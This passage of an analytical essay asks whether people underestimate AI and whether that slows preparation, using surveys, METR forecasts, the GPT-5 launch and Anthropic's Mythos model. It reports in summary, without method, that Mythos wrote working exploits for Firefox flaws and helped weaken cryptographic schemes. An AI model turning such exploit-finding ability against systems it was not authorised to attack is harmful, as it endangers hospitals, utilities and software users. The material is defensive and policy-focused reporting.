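People also overestimate AI, sometimes on very easy tasks. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 people. The tasks included naming an Olympic medallist and adding 27 and 56. On average, people expected a chatbot to save them 55.7 seconds per task. It saved 7.5 seconds, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. On the easier versions, people who used the chatbot took 10 seconds longer than people who didn't, largely because they had to type or paste in the question.

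Practice with AI made this worse. In the third study, the researchers had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI for later tasks. Those who had started with AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others, and were also more inclined to think it would be quicker.

Participants in Yu and colleagues' study overestimated how convenient AI is, but they weren't wrong about its ability, since any current chatbot can add 27 and 56. A person could overestimate how much AI would help with a sum now and still greatly underestimate how much it will progress by 2030.

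Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Between 63% and 70% trusted LLMs at least somewhat for accurate information about elections, health, the law, climate change and public services. On most topics, respondents trusted LLMs less than experts or search engines but more than newspapers and television. 77% were enthusiastic about the benefits and 70% worried about the risks, so at least 47% felt both.

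These figures probably overstate how much the British trust AI. Enock and Margetts recruited people through a website for paid online research, which tends to attract those who are comfortable with technology. Almost 93% of their sample had tried an LLM, compared with 58% in an Ipsos study for the BBC that they cite. Trusting a chatbot "somewhat" also doesn't necessarily mean overestimating it, because it may well be right about how to renew a passport. To find out whether people overestimate a chatbot, researchers would have to compare people's trust with its accuracy on the same questions.

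Other misjudgements have little to do with how capable AI is. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios about an invented chatbot called Waso. Each described a use, such as finding nut-free recipes for a friend with an allergy, and then something that went wrong. People were widely aware of failures that show up in the output, such as made-up facts, but often missed earlier causes, such as how the developer had collected its data. The stochastic parrots paper discusses those causes at length, but the popular phrase refers only to the output.

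### Forecasts that have come due

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than opinions about it, once enough time has passed. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and "superforecasters". It also surveys members of the public. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

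In April and May 2026 it asked all three groups about METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete. The survey used a standard of 80% success, stricter than the 50% behind the figures Bregman cites. The longest task that met this standard was 1.5 hours long when the survey opened. The institute published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
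|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task by the end of 2026 (median) | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year AI manages 8-hour tasks (median) | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Level of impact by 2040, out of 10 (mean) | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |

On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That was above the public's median forecast for the end of the year and only 18 minutes below the experts'. With more than seven months left and stronger models coming, all three groups had almost certainly guessed too low.

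The later dates look doubtful too. By August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes at the same standard, according to a forum user's post at the time in *tdko's shortform*. Going from 25 minutes to 186 in nine months takes about 2.9 doublings, or one roughly every three months. Reaching eight hours would take another 1.4 doublings, or a little over four months at the same pace. The doubling time would have to lengthen to about eight years for the public's median of 2037 to be right, and to about three years for the experts' 2030. Two results make a crude trend, and METR may have changed its tasks between them, but either slowdown would still be remarkable.

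Other forecasters have expected too much. The forecast curve in *AI 2027* reached four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out at 25 minutes, tdko doubted that any model would get close that year, and none did. The scenario also had AI scoring 85% on SWE-bench, which tests the ability to fix real software, by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. The delays were fairly short, though. Mythos got most of the way to four hours by the following May, and the best SWE-bench score has since gone well past 85%. The scenario's larger claims, about what happens after AI automates AI research, haven't been tested yet.

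Researchers who measure AI professionally can underestimate it too. One group tests how hard a problem a model can solve without first writing out any reasoning, with difficulty again measured by how long the problem would take a person. Using data up to April 2026, they predicted that models could pass seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The group's *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Even the lowest of those figures is above their forecast for 2028. The range is wide because Astra gets nearly everything in their test right.

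Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, have moved both earlier and later. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* tracks people who have published dates for AGI's arrival. In 2023 and 2024 they moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they moved them later. Everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. Forecasters who steadily underestimated AI would have kept moving their dates earlier. This group seems to have reacted to the latest models, and it overcorrected in 2025.

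The institute's panel is still much more cautious than Anthropic's staff. Its median expert gives an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if they do, expects it in 2050. The definition is demanding, since the system has to outperform 90% of professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost. The "level of impact" in the table uses a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. The experts who answered in both 2025 and 2026 raised their average by 0.20 in nine months and the superforecasters raised theirs by 0.39, while the public's average barely changed.

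The public expects less from AI than experts do, and experts expect less than Anthropic's staff do. On METR's test, where forecasts can be compared with an actual result, every group guessed too low, and the public was furthest off.

### Why people guess too low

Superforecasters have underestimated AI, and nobody has suggested that descriptions such as "spicy autocomplete" misled them. Part of the error probably comes from the difficulty of imagining fast growth. People tend to expect roughly as much change in the next few years as in the last few, and that guess is always too low when something keeps doubling. Other causes would have to explain the rest, mainly the much later dates the public predicts and the low opinion of AI among some academics and writers.

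Experience with weak models is the most plausible of these explanations. Axios' *The AI twilight zone* (2026) reports that most people find AI little more than a cleverer Google search, while many of those who build it are frightened of it. The two groups often use different products, and *Humanity's First Exam* found that cheap models do far worse than the best ones even on easy questions. People who use strong models also report that AI can do more. According to IT之家's *Anthropic调研：约半数Claude用户称AI已可承担一半以上的工作* (2026), a third of the roughly 9,700 Claude users Anthropic surveyed said AI could already do between 30% and 60% of their work, and another 18% said it could do more than that, whereas the average American worker expects 28% by 2030.

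Claude users chose to use Claude, though, and presumably more of them work at a computer. The experience theory is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's main finding. If weak chatbots had misled the public, the public should have disagreed with the staff about present systems as well as future ones. And Yu and colleagues found that using AI could make people's judgement worse. Researchers could test the theory by giving a random half of a group the best paid model and its agent tools for a month. If weak models are the problem, that half should raise its forecasts. People who doubt AI because they despise the companies would have much less reason to change their minds.

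Slow academic publishing, which Bowman noticed in 2021, can mislead only people who rely on research papers or on news stories about them. It might explain why doctors, lecturers or government advisers have a low opinion of AI, but it hardly explains the same opinion among the general public. If it is the cause, these professionals' estimates should match the performance of older systems. For example, a doctor asked how well AI diagnoses rare diseases should give a figure close to a 2024 chatbot's score, and should revise it quickly on seeing a newer result.

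Some people may distrust AI because of cryptocurrency. The exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, the same month that ChatGPT came out, and some of the investors and commentators who had promoted digital coins immediately began promoting AI. Anyone who had just watched one supposed revolution fail had a decent reason to discount the next. But there seems to be no good survey evidence of a lasting effect. If there was one, people who lost money on cryptocurrency should rate AI lower than otherwise similar people who never bought any. They should also be most suspicious of claims from investors, and much less suspicious of a mathematician describing a proof.

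Dislike of AI companies is better documented, at least as a widespread feeling. In the Public Record survey, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies, and 64% feared job losses. With so little trust, people might well dismiss true announcements along with false ones. But 75% of people in the same survey rated AI at least as good as humans at research, so many must distrust the companies while thinking highly of their products. To test whether dislike lowers estimates of AI, researchers could show people the same test result, telling half that it came from Anthropic and the rest that it came from a university. If dislike does have this effect, the Anthropic group should believe the result less.

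Dismissive phrases are the explanation with the weakest support so far. Experiments have found that small changes in wording have little effect, and nobody has tested these phrases in particular. The phrases describe what AI is now, so they should distort beliefs about present systems the most, but surveys find that the public's beliefs about those systems are its most accurate. The phrases could still influence the people who use them, such as the writers and editors in Kagan-Kans's essay.

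These causes are hard to separate because the same people are often exposed to several of them. A lecturer might have tried a free chatbot in 2023, read papers about models from 2022, disliked the companies from the start and called language models stochastic parrots ever since. A single survey could show that the lecturer knows the phrase and underrates AI, but not which came first. Researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly, recording which models they use, what they read and when they first heard the phrase. If the phrase itself contributes to underestimation, people's estimates of AI should fall after they hear it, compared with the estimates of people who have the same politics and use the same models but haven't heard it yet.

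## Whether underestimating AI reduces preparation

The last step in the argument is that underestimating AI leads people to prepare less for it. Nobody can randomly assign governments their beliefs about AI, so the evidence is a handful of cases in which people seem to have prepared late, or early, because of what they thought AI could do. Writers pick these cases because something dramatic happened, so the cases probably make beliefs look more influential than they usually are.

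### GPT-5 and the White House

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and the launch went badly. The software that chose which version of the model answered each question was broken, and users ran into tight limits. Many people had also expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* points out that the model was right on the trend in METR's measurements, but the popular story was that AI had begun to stall.

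David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded to the launch with a long post on X. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), he wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong", meaning the prediction that one company's model would improve itself until it left all the others behind. He said that five American companies were instead competing closely, though he allowed that this could change. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further, calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong".

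This alarmed the blogger Zvi (2025), who replied in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*. He grants that Krishnan's view is reasonable if "imminent" means within six months or perhaps a year. But he objects that officials then make policy as if AGI were decades away, when one disappointing product can't show that it is.

Policy on chips did change at about the same time. President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia and AMD sell certain AI chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, and said he might also allow a downgraded version of a more powerful chip. Chip controls make sense only if AI is powerful, so underestimating AI could cause this kind of damage. But Nvidia had announced in July, before GPT-5 came out, that the government would let it resume these sales. White House technology staff reportedly never vetted the revenue deal, so their low expectations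 of AGI may not have mattered.

The Trump administration's general approach predates GPT-5. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, Trump revoked Joe Biden's order on safety testing on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. GPT-5's reception may have made it easier to continue this approach. Transformer's prediction that conversations about preparing for very powerful AI would now "seem less urgent" is plausible, but there seems to be no record of an official dropping a planned safeguard because of GPT-5.

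Sacks also didn't think of AI as a parrot. He wrote of its "wondrous progress", and the text that the economics blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *David Sacks is correct* (2025) mentions "strong improvement". He admired the technology and wanted American companies to win with it, but he doubted that it would get out of control or put huge numbers of people out of work. Someone can neglect preparation because they are enthusiastic about AI, and correcting the sceptics' vocabulary wouldn't change that.

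### Mythos and the charge of marketing

Eight months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it would not release to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), only a handpicked group of technology and security companies would get access until Anthropic had safeguards for the model's most dangerous abilities. Project Glasswing gave about 50 organisations access to find and fix flaws, with up to $100 million in free use. Mythos had already found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, it wrote 181 working exploits (programs that use a flaw to break in), compared with two by Anthropic's previous best model.

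Some people thought Anthropic's Mythos announcement was mostly advertising. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quotes an expert who said it "smells overhyped" because Anthropic had announced a powerful model that outsiders couldn't evaluate. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), writing with David Lie in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, was more careful, saying that Anthropic seemed to be trying to act responsibly but had shown the public only "a highlight reel". Outsiders couldn't tell how often the model reported flaws that weren't there. By June, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) was calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

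Outside tests have settled part of the disagreement over Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities. The British government's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a wide 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI also found that sceptics who rated Mythos no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were often looking at results for an early version, which explains some of the disagreement.

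Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw it already knows about. The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. The number of serious flaws published by 21 major organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But these organisations were suddenly spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos's abilities "aren't just 'hype'", and that wide access to them would force everyone to patch software much faster.

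People who described Mythos as marketing were right to ask for evidence and partly right about its ability to find flaws, but any who concluded that there was nothing to prepare for were wrong. Anthropic surely gained from the publicity, but a company can also gain from publicity about a real danger.

### The White House changes course

The US government's response to Anthropic's Mythos model is the best evidence that beliefs about AI affect what a government does. In June 2025 the Trump administration took the word "safety" out of the name of the US AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised its standards would no longer limit innovators. By May 2026, Platformer reports, the same administration was discussing a formal review of new models before their release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the renamed institute early access to their models. The White House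 opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, and the National Security Agency was using the model to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June called for companies to show the government their top models up to 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July.

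This comparison is unusually good because many of the same people were in charge throughout. Zvi writes in *Claude Mythos #3* that people "were warned, but refused to believe", and that key people now believe. If that's right, the government lost more than a year of practice at testing models because key people didn't believe the warnings. Biden's order had already required companies to test their models and share the results.

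Other things had changed by May, though. Sacks had left his job as AI adviser. Voters, including many of Trump's own, were angry about data centres. The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic over military use of its models, which gave it another reason to want control of them. Some officials probably revoked Biden's order because Biden had issued it. Platformer's columnist, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, treats Mythos as the cause. The timing supports him, but it can't show how much each factor mattered.

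Even on the most favourable reading, the belief changed because a model did something frightening, not because someone persuaded officials to stop using a dismissive phrase. In The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, describes a similar change in his field. He recalls that AI-written security reports used to be so bad that they were "kind of funny", so his low opinion of them was fair. Then, about a month before he spoke, "the world switched", and he changed his mind because the reports were good.

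### Flaws found and flaws fixed

Some organisations that took the Mythos model seriously fixed their software quickly, as would be expected if disbelief were the main thing holding defenders back. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing the model. Companies using an Anthropic tool with a weaker Claude model patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Progress was much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to such projects, and the maintainers had patched 75. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives three reasons for the low number. It was still early in the 90 days that the industry usually allows for a repair, some maintainers patch without announcing it, and many were overloaded. Several asked the company to slow down because they needed more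 time to design patches, which shows that they believed the flaws were real. The companies were faster largely because they were repairing their own code, usually with paid staff.

The gap has widened since. In May, the dashboard figures copied to a mailing list by Openwall (2026) showed that 1,596 flaws of all kinds had been reported to 281 projects and 97 had been patched. By early November, Anthropic's public list had 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). In about two months, the company had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

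Those figures make the project look worse than it probably is. VulnCheck, a security company, found that Anthropic had made only 7,349 of the findings public. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) checked VulnCheck's criticisms against Anthropic's dashboard and thinks only some of them are valid. The list leaves out whatever Microsoft, Cisco and other partners find and quietly patch in their own products, which could well be most of the benefit.

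Still, overwork may not explain everything. The 1,596 flaws reported by May come to fewer than six per project, and Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious one at two weeks. A maintainer who fixed six in turn would have finished in about twelve weeks, by the middle of August. This estimate is rough, because the flaws were probably concentrated in a few projects and the average covers only those that were patched, but it leaves room for other causes. Distrust could be one of them, since maintainers who have wasted enough time on bad reports may well ignore a good one. They had been receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written reports, and curl rejected 19 of the 34 published reports it received from one of Anthropic's scanners.

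That would be a case of low expectations slowing preparation, though the cause would be bad reports rather than descriptions like "spicy autocomplete". Better reports should help. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. But maintainers still need fixes, as Wolf and Cochran (2026) argue in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*.

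Curl is also a counterexample to the idea that people who doubt claims about AI neglect to prepare for it. Its lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that Mythos found flaws better than earlier tools had. But he had already used several of those earlier AI scanners, and curl was about as well prepared as any program. He doubted one company's announcement without doubting that AI was useful. An organisation that shared his opinion of Mythos but had never scanned its code could be in serious trouble.

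Anthropic admits that most of the advice it gave defenders in May was not new. It told them to install patches faster, keep thorough logs and require more than a password to log in. Hospitals and water companies that hadn't done these things by 2026 had been neglecting them for years, since before AI was a reason to do them. Lack of money and staff explains this neglect at least as well as underestimating AI does. A better test would be to ask a few hundred security managers how capable they think AI is, then compare how quickly organisations with similar budgets install the next urgent patch.

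### A warning without the evidence

In December 2026, people had to decide whether to act on a discovery whose details were not public. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to new encryption. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that AI companies had privately warned the government beforehand. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer "post-quantum" standards do not share the weaknesses.

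Both companies clearly believed their own warning, since they moved their switch to the new standards forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. The agencies they had told in advance also acted. Everyone else had to take the claim largely on trust, though The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. That confirmation is a better answer to the charge that such warnings are marketing than Anthropic had in April.

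Acting before the details come out matters here because delay can cause irreversible harm. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can break the encryption. Suppose a hospital takes four years to change its encryption, and its patient records need to stay private for 20. Anyone who copies the records during those four years can read them if they learn to break the old encryption within the following 20, and no later patch will protect those copies.

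Although few people had foreseen what AI would do, the world was fairly well placed to respond because governments and companies had spent years preparing for quantum computers, which could also break much of today's encryption. The new standards already existed, and Trump had signed an order in June that gave agencies deadlines between 2030 and 2035 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in July that if there was ever "a perfect time" for AI to get good at breaking codes, this was it, because the move to new algorithms was under way (quoted in Willison, 2026).

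Someone who thought AI was only autocomplete but worried about quantum computers would have supported the right preparation for the wrong reason. Narayanan and Kapoor hope for this sort of overlap when they recommend measures that work against several threats. But it was partly luck. The deadlines of 2030 and later suited a threat that most people thought was years away, and a government that expected AI to find such weaknesses in 2026 might have set earlier deadlines.

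There had been public signs. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how Mythos Preview had helped researchers greatly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and find a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use. In late November, Anthropic published research that lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the kind of mathematics behind HAWK and some of the new post-quantum standards. Some security experts angrily pointed out that widely used encryption was unaffected. They were right about that research, but it didn't show that AI posed no threat to encryption in use, and the NSA's announcement came only a few days later. It's too early to say whether those experts will be slower to change their systems.

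### Whether the left stayed away

American politics offers a different test. In February 2026 Kagan-Kans warned that the left was leaving the subject of AI to the right because it believed the technology was fake. His essay in Transformer made exceptions for politicians, including Sanders and Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress on a platform heavy on AI regulation. Bores said constituents came to him worried about what AI could do. Kagan-Kans's prediction was therefore mainly about intellectuals and what would happen if everyone else listened to them.

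By December the left was involved in AI policy. Bracy's Californian coalition had been working on the assumption that AI would profoundly affect society and the economy. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, two of them led by Democrats. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

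The bills differ in how far they go. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. People would have little reason to support these measures if they thought of AI as autocomplete rather than as a technology that is, or soon will be, extremely powerful.

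None of them is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start even if it passed. If preparation means having protections in place before the harm arrives, the left had drafted protections but not yet put many in place at the federal level. Some of the reasons are unrelated to beliefs about AI. Democrats controlled neither house of Congress when they won both in November 2026, and they don't take over until January. Even then, a bill will need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

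The election is weak evidence of how capable people think AI is. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though groups campaigning for AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly. Bracy attributes much of the left's progress to how badly the AI industry has behaved. On her account, public anger led to much of the progress that a better understanding of the technology might have brought.

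Kagan-Kans could also reply that politicians succeeded by ignoring the magazines, which would support his view of them. But then the magazines' dismissive language didn't influence preparation the way he feared.

The most prominent dismissal of the autumn came from Trump, who on 14 September called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). Three weeks later, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (2026), he set up an AI task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026) reports that in November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

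It's hard to find a stable belief in these remarks, let alone one that predicts policy. A president can call extinction a hoax and still think AI is powerful enough to need its own intelligence task force. Trump also seems to have kept opposing regulation, whatever he came to think about the risks. Someone forecasting American AI policy from the word "hoax" would not have expected the task force, and the task force's name would probably have led them to expect more regulation.

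### Alarms that came to nothing

People who think AI is very powerful can also harm preparation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that talk of a race to AGI gives governments "an excuse to sit on their hands" while existing systems affect people's lives. Another worry is that premature warnings make people ignore later ones.

The standard example is GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI announced that it would hold back the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because people might use it to produce convincing fake news. Some researchers thought this was sensible, while others called it a publicity stunt. OpenAI released larger versions in stages over the year and published the full model in November. The Decoder notes that the feared harms never materialised, perhaps partly because similar models were already available by then.

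People still remembered the warning about GPT-2 seven years later. Commenting on Schneier's post about Mythos, one reader accepted that the model was an advance but dismissed the claim that it was too dangerous to release as marketing, "just like" the claim about GPT-2. This is an example of the false-alarm effect. The earlier warning also made Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, suspicious. He thought that calling a model too dangerous was a great way to get attention, but he still expected Anthropic's caution to be justified.

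A missed forecast may have done more damage inside the White House. When one of the creators of *AI 2027* said that events were moving more slowly than the scenario had predicted, Krishnan reacted angrily and, according to Marcus's *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, felt that he had been sold "a bill of goods". Vance had also mentioned the scenario, so it had reached people with power. But Krishnan had already declared imminent AGI disproven after GPT-5, so the revised forecast probably hardened his existing opinion.

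Research on tornadoes shows that false alarms can do harm. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter used records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 to test whether tornadoes killed or injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms, meaning that no tornado followed. After accounting for other differences, such as the strength of the storm, an increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

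They also found that longer notice of a tornado saved lives, and that the two effects were about equally large. Forecasters therefore couldn't expect to reduce casualties simply by issuing fewer warnings, because they would also miss more tornadoes.

These numbers are hard to apply to AI because AI warnings differ from tornado warnings. A family in Oklahoma may hear several tornado warnings a year and find out within the hour whether each was right. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was a single announcement, and no event as clear as a tornado could show whether it was justified. The study makes it reasonable to think that a long run of failed predictions about AI would weaken people's response to the next one, but it doesn't show that one cautious release in 2019 had that effect. If that release had done much damage, one would expect a weak response to Mythos. Instead, about 50 organisations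 joined Glasswing and the White House reversed its policy within weeks, although they could test the model or talk to people who had.

The warnings of 2026 will be a harder test because they gave a timeframe. In June, intelligence agencies told leaders in a joint statement that the timeline for advanced attacks was "not years, it is months", as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies used much the same words in an open letter. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), they expected hospitals and water treatment plants to face a swarm of attacks.

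If the swarm doesn't come, many people will decide that the letter was hype. They may be right, but a successful defence would look much the same. VulnCheck counts 442 officially catalogued flaws that Anthropic is credited with finding, and attackers are known to have used only two of them. The flaws may never have been very dangerous, or defenders may have fixed them first. To tell the difference, someone would have to record which hospitals patched after the warning and which didn't, then see which ones attackers got into.
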